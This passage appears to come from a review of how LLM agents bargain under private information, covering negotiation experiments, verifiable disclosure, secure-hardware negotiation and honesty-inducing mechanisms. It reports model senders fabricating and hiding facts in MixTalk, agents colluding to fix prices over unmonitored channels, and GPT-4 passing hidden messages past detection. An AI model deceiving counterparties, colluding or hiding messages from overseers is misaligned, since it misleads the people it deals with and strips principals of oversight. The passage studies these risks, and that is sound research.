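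Of the 2,160 negotiations in which nine models bargained with copies of themselves, 98.9 per cent ended in agreement. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Liang and Xu penalised delay by multiplying each side's profit by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9 for every extra round. The table divides the models by capability into three groups of three.

| Agents | Rounds | Surplus before cost of delay | Surplus after cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
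|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

Agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in almost a fifth of negotiations between baseline models, at least one side accepted such a contract. The more capable flagship models never did. They also agreed on better quantities, but they negotiated for longer, and the cost of delay cancelled out their advantage.

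That loss depends heavily on the assumed penalty for delay, which Liang and Xu call a stress test because a round between LLM agents takes only seconds. Private information is unlikely to explain most of the delay, because the perfect reasoners in the equilibrium had the same information as the LLM agents and still finished sooner. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, four of the five models took about as many rounds, or more, when both sides knew both limits.

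Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units on average, midway between what the two types of buyer needed. A better opening offer would have been one that high-demand buyers accepted at once and low-demand buyers rejected. GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner when it had a larger reasoning budget, so this part of the delay may shrink as models improve.

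Private information can also make a deal worse than it needed to be. A landlord who dislikes finding new tenants and a tenant who wants to stay could both gain from a long lease, but only if they discover each other's preference. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested negotiations over several terms at once, in 160 tasks that included flat rentals and food delivery. Agents usually reached an agreement but failed to uncover the other side's preferences, so they missed trades that would have benefited both. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The score also reflects how quickly agents agreed, so the failure to uncover preferences accounts for only part of the shortfall.

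In a test by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the informed side appeared to benefit. A supplier and a purchaser had ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's maximum price 120 in one setting, and 70 and 150 in the other, so the surplus was always 80. The researchers gave the supplier progressively more information: a hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation that it was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally its exact maximum price.

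Suppliers who knew the purchaser's ceiling obtained up to 56 per cent of the surplus in the first setting (a price of about 85) and 68 per cent in the second (about 124). In the second setting, the two sides reached almost no deals when suppliers knew that the purchaser had no alternative but did not know its ceiling. Such a supplier knows it can demand a high price but not how high, so it may well ask for too much.

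This evidence is thin, however, because Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and they acknowledge that the surviving records of individual runs cannot be matched to the conditions. The purchasers also had a deadline and no other supplier, which weakens a bargaining position regardless of what the supplier knows. The result therefore does little to offset the opposite finding from Miceli-Barone and colleagues' much larger experiment.

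A worthwhile deal always existed in the price experiments of Miceli-Barone et al., Liang et al. and Huang et al., so none of the three measures the loss that the theorem predicts. Measuring it would require the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible values to overlap, so that an agent could not tell whether a stubborn partner was bluffing or really had nothing to gain from a deal.

### Unequal skill and unequal information

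An agent can get a worse price because it knows less or because it bargains less well. Liang and Xu's experiments separate these causes because the seller never knew the buyer's demand, whichever model played the role. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept 47.7 per cent when the roles were reversed. Since sellers had the same information in both cases, the 17-point difference reflects how the models bargained. More capable models did not always do better against models from other companies, though. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 per cent when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google.

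For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then negotiated without further human input. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

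Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did. The averages may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, since Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising partners.

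Participants did not seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. They had seen the results of all four runs but did not know which model had represented them. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 about a third of the time.

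The difference in prices comes from unequal skill. A participant's agent started with the same instructions whichever model ran it, so Haiku's worse results were not due to its principal telling it less. A stronger agent may learn more about the other side during a negotiation, but doing so is also a skill.

The information asymmetry here is between the users and the company that supplied the agents, not between the two bargaining agents. It did not cause the lower prices, since the bike's owner would still have received $38 if Anthropic had revealed that the selling agent was Haiku. But the participants' ignorance removes their reason to switch to a better agent. It could also make the market for agents resemble the one for used cars, because customers who cannot recognise a good agent will not pay extra for one.

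Anthropic deliberately hid which model represented each person, so the experiment shows that people struggled to recognise a weak agent from its results, not that they would ignore a label. Even if users knew which model represented them, those who could afford only the weaker one would still get worse prices.

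## Making private information verifiable, and other remedies

The owner of a good used car wants buyers to know its condition but cannot convince them. Verifiable disclosure would solve this problem. It means revealing information in a form that the receiver can check and the sender cannot fake, such as a report from an inspector both sides trust. Once proof is available, even owners who would rather say nothing may disclose what they know, because buyers start to ask why they are silent.

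### The unravelling argument

Economists call this process unravelling. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested it with a game. A sender receives a whole number from 1 to 5, which represents the quality of a product, and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

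Suppose all five numbers are equally likely and every sender stays silent. Receivers guess 3, the average, so senders with a 5 do better by disclosing it. Once they do, the average among the silent senders falls to 2.5, and senders with a 4 disclose too. The average then falls to 2, so senders with a 3 disclose, and then to 1.5, so senders with a 2 disclose. Only senders with a 1 gain nothing by disclosing, so receivers correctly guess 1 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 2 would have preferred that everyone stay silent, but they cannot stop senders with higher numbers from disclosing.

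The 324 people in the experiment only partly followed this logic. About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or 5 disclosed it, but most senders with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 was the most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when participants learned the true number after every round. A buyer's agent that never finds out the quality of what it bought would not get this feedback.

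Hammond and colleagues cite unravelling as a reason to give AI agents ways to disclose and verify private information. But unravelling can stop early even if every receiver reasons perfectly.

One obstacle is the cost of proof. Suppose that a product's value to buyers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and that a certificate of that value costs the seller 100. Sellers whose products are worth less than 200 will not buy a certificate, so buyers pay 100, the average value of that group, for an uncertified product. A seller whose product is worth exactly 200 ends up with 100 either way, since with a certificate the product sells for 200, minus the 100 spent on certification.

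*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that even when disclosure is costly, every seller may disclose if disastrously low values are common enough. Uncertified products are then so bad on average that even the seller of a poor one gains by paying for proof. With ageing data, however, any fee, however small, can prevent full disclosure. In a model from *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), agents hold exact observations of a quantity that drifts back towards its average, so old observations are worth little more than even older ones. Holders of stale data therefore gain too little from proving its age to justify the fee.

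Another obstacle is that receivers may not know whether the sender has any proof. If half of the senders in the number game had no means of showing their number, the silent group would include many with a 4 or 5, and receivers would guess about 2.6. Senders with a 2 would then gain by staying silent, though senders with a 3 would still disclose. This obstacle should shrink if means of proof become standard among AI agents, since an agent could no longer plausibly claim to lack them.

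Proving a claim may also reveal other facts that the receiver can use against the sender. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak and which of two locations is vulnerable. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the vulnerable location but lose more from attacking the other, so it will not attack on a guess. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which location is vulnerable.

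A numerical example shows why a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 2 wins with a probability of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. If it thinks Country 2 has only a one-in-four chance of being strong, it does better to offer 0.2, which gives it 0.65 on average even though a strong Country 2 will fight. If an inspection showed that Country 2 was strong, Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6. Country 2 already expects that much from war, so it would gain nothing from the higher offer, and it would also face an attack on its weak point.

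### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Each player hands its decisions to a program that can read the other players' programs before it reveals anything. Country 2's program could disclose its country's strength and weak point only to a program that commits Country 1 to an agreed split and to no attack. Against any other program, it would disclose nothing, and Country 2 would fight. The agreed split might give Country 2 a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, which leaves both countries better off than war would.

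The paper's main theorem applies to any number of players and any feasible outcome, meaning one that some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, can produce. Such an outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure while the others punished it. The punishment may depend on the deviating player not knowing the others' private information, so the programs share their information with each other but withhold it from any player that departs from the agreement.

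These outcomes don't have to be incentive compatible. If Country 2 only reported its strength, a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.7 instead of 0.3. Here the split depends on what Country 2 has proved, so there is no need to deter false reports or reward honesty. Agents with these abilities could therefore reach the efficient deals that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out when the other side cannot check private information.

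The assumptions are demanding. Agents must be able to prove their private information, read each other's commitments and rely on them. They must also settle on one of many possible agreements. In the simplest version, a program cooperates only with the exact programs it was written to accept, so two programs from different developers could end up punishing each other even if both were designed to cooperate.

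DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a more flexible program, which simulates its counterparts and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. Programs could simulate each other forever, so each one has a small probability *ε* of disclosing its private information and cooperating unconditionally, which ends the chain of simulations. A program that cheats can exploit this, but it gains at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if *ε* is 0.01.

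Reading an agent's code may itself reveal the agent's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report back only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities that their framework requires.

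An agent usually runs on someone else's computer, and this host could swap the model or forge its answers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for outsiders to check that an output came from the declared model and tools. For agents that call a model over the internet, it uses notarised records of the connection, typically with an overhead of less than three times a direct call. The host can still selectively suppress outputs, and proving which model produced an answer does not show what the model will do next.

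### Negotiating inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs a program in isolation, so outsiders cannot read or alter what happens inside. It can also produce an attestation, a proof that a particular program is running in it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using TEEs to sell inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to show what it is worth, but a buyer who hears the description can use the idea without paying. The inventor therefore says nothing, and the two miss a deal that would benefit both.

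In the proposed scheme, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the seller's agent reveals the invention and the two agents negotiate. If both accept a price, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything. Human negotiators cannot do the same, because they would remember the invention even if the deal failed.

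Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with the buyer's investment and half that, 0.4, if the seller develops it alone. A deal creates a gain of 0.4, which the two split equally in the model. The buyer pays 0.6, the seller's 0.4 plus half the gain, and keeps 0.2. Without the TEE, the seller would have 0.4 and the buyer nothing.

TEEs can protect a secret only up to a certain value, beyond which it is worth stealing. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that a certain number of providers would have to collude to reconstruct it. The secret is safe as long as each colluder's expected share of the proceeds is smaller than its expected penalty, so heavier penalties raise the limit. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller reveals only as much as the hardware can protect.

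The agents will sometimes misjudge the price, so the scheme gives the buyer's agent a budget cap and lets the seller's agent reject low offers. In one example, the buyer stopped gaining from the scheme once errors reached 0.4 without the cap and 0.6 with it.

Stephenson and colleagues compare this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A buyer who cannot see the product may not know what to ask. For example, a seller could prove that its product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, but a buyer expecting a forklift might receive an elephant. The proof might also reveal too much, since knowing that something is possible can help a rival.

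TEEs are not perfectly secure either. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists attacks that reveal secrets through a program's timing or memory access patterns. It also describes other uses for agents that can commit to forgetting, such as an auctioneer that forgets the losing bids and so cannot exploit them later.

The scheme works only if agents recognise when it is safe to disclose information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten models, ten inventions and four descriptions of the agent's surroundings. They ran each combination five times, or 2,000 runs in total. A buyer's agent asked for technical details, and another model scored the seller's reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

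| What the seller's agent learned | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE, messages may leak | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| TEE, according to its instructions | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| The same, and the attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| The same, but the attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. A successful one barely changed the average, because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but cannot reliably verify safety. They also call the models partly gullible, because a bare claim of protection raised disclosure by almost half. But the claim appeared in the agent's own instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a stranger's assurance. GPT-5.2's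 behaviour without protection is more worrying, because it disclosed more than half of the details after being warned that they might leak.

GPT-4o's drop after a successful attestation is hard to interpret. At least half of its replies in that condition disclosed nothing, which could reflect either distrust or trouble with the attestation tool. None of the agents ran in a TEE, and Bottazzi and Park point out that a real one would have hidden the replies they needed to score. In their earlier test with the board game *Diplomacy*, LLM players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under TEE-style rules.

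Erasing the record also hides the exchange from the agents' own principals, who see only the final agreement, if there is one. An inventor could not find out whether its agent had bungled a good deal. Rival sellers' agents could use the same channel to fix prices. On an open channel they would have to disguise their messages, which is difficult but possible. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time.

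A full record would not remove this problem, since Rauba and colleagues argue that even seeing an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent. Principals can also set limits in advance, such as a budget cap, which requires no record. The TEE could also check each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it, using a filter like the one Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) built for ordinary channels in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. Such a filter catches only the violations its designers foresaw. The loss of oversight seems acceptable for the one-off sale of an invention, where a leak would leave the seller with nothing to sell, but it is much harder to justify between competitors that set prices every day.

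### Claims that are only partly checkable

Many real messages mix verifiable claims with unverifiable ones, or cheap talk. For example, a job applicant can document a degree but not a talent for teamwork. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies such messages with a game called MixTalk. A sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the receiver can check. Each check reduces the receiver's payoff, and after checking, the receiver estimates all the attributes. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

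How the sender misled the receiver depended on what the receiver could check. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more when all checks were removed. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of everything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate in this condition and least accurate without checks.

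The unravelling argument implies that receivers should have assumed the worst about the missing facts. In the games with 24 attributes, at least three of the five models instead assumed they were close to average. This may be less naive than the human receivers' guesses in the number game, because MixTalk senders also omit facts to avoid the cost of a claim.

Among the five models, good senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was the second-best sender and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. But GPT-4.1 mini came last in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a rule. Receivers can also learn to check more selectively. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast statistics on which claims the best receivers had checked and how much they had spent. In the larger games, this cut its checking costs by 18.7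 per cent and raised its average payoff by 6.5 per cent.

### Choosing who learns what

A market operator that already holds the agents' private information can decide how much to pass on and to whom, a choice economists call information design. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested it on ten models, including several released that autumn, in *Who Should Know What?* (2026). In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. The market matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

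Each agent knew its own value or cost. When they also knew how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade, and Grok 4.7 agents 97.4 per cent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1 and 62.1 per cent. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many pairs did not trade.

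Exact information was more useful when good deals were hard to find. In negotiations over two resources, it lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten resources, which allow many more possible exchanges, it helped nine of the ten models. Exact information helps an agent both to find a good deal and to press for a larger share of it.

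A mediator can use exact information about what agents value to propose exchanges without letting the agents exploit that information in bargaining. When Erdogan and colleagues had a mediator propose exchanges for both agents to accept or reject, full information led to nearly the maximum gains. In direct negotiations over the same resources, agents did better with rankings alone than with full information. But the researchers supplied the true values, whereas a mediator in a real market would have to obtain them from agents that may gain by lying.

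### Rewarding honest reports

Some rules remove the incentive to misreport private information. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid those amounts, the third wins and pays 65. Bidding less would not lower its price and might lose it the item. A bid above 90 would change the result only if another agent had also bid more than 90, and the winner would then pay more than the item is worth to it. Each agent's best strategy is therefore to bid its true value, whatever the others bid.

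Albayaydh and Zhao ran this auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100, but on average it was less than 1 below the true value. The right agent won all 60 auctions. Albayaydh and Zhao read the difference between the models as evidence that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over to LLM agents. But they did not test an auction that rewards bidding below one's true value, so the results don't show whether the rules made Llama 4 Scout honest or it would have reported its value anyway.

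Peer prediction, which Hammond and colleagues also recommend exploring, rewards honesty about facts that nobody can check by comparing agents' reports with those of others who observed the same thing. Suppose two agents inspect the same car. Each finds a fault 10 per cent of the time, and when one does, the other also does 40 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for any matching reports would fail, because an agent that found a fault would expect the other to report a sound car and would do the same. If the reward for agreeing on a fault is instead 5, an agent that finds one expects to earn 2 by reporting it and 0.6 by hiding it. An agent that finds no fault expects to earn about 0.93 by saying so and 0.33 by inventing one.

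Each agent therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest. But the two could earn 5 every time by always reporting a fault, so the designer must guard against collusion. Peer prediction also needs at least two agents with related information, so it is unsuitable for a fact that only one agent knows, such as a buyer's reservation price.
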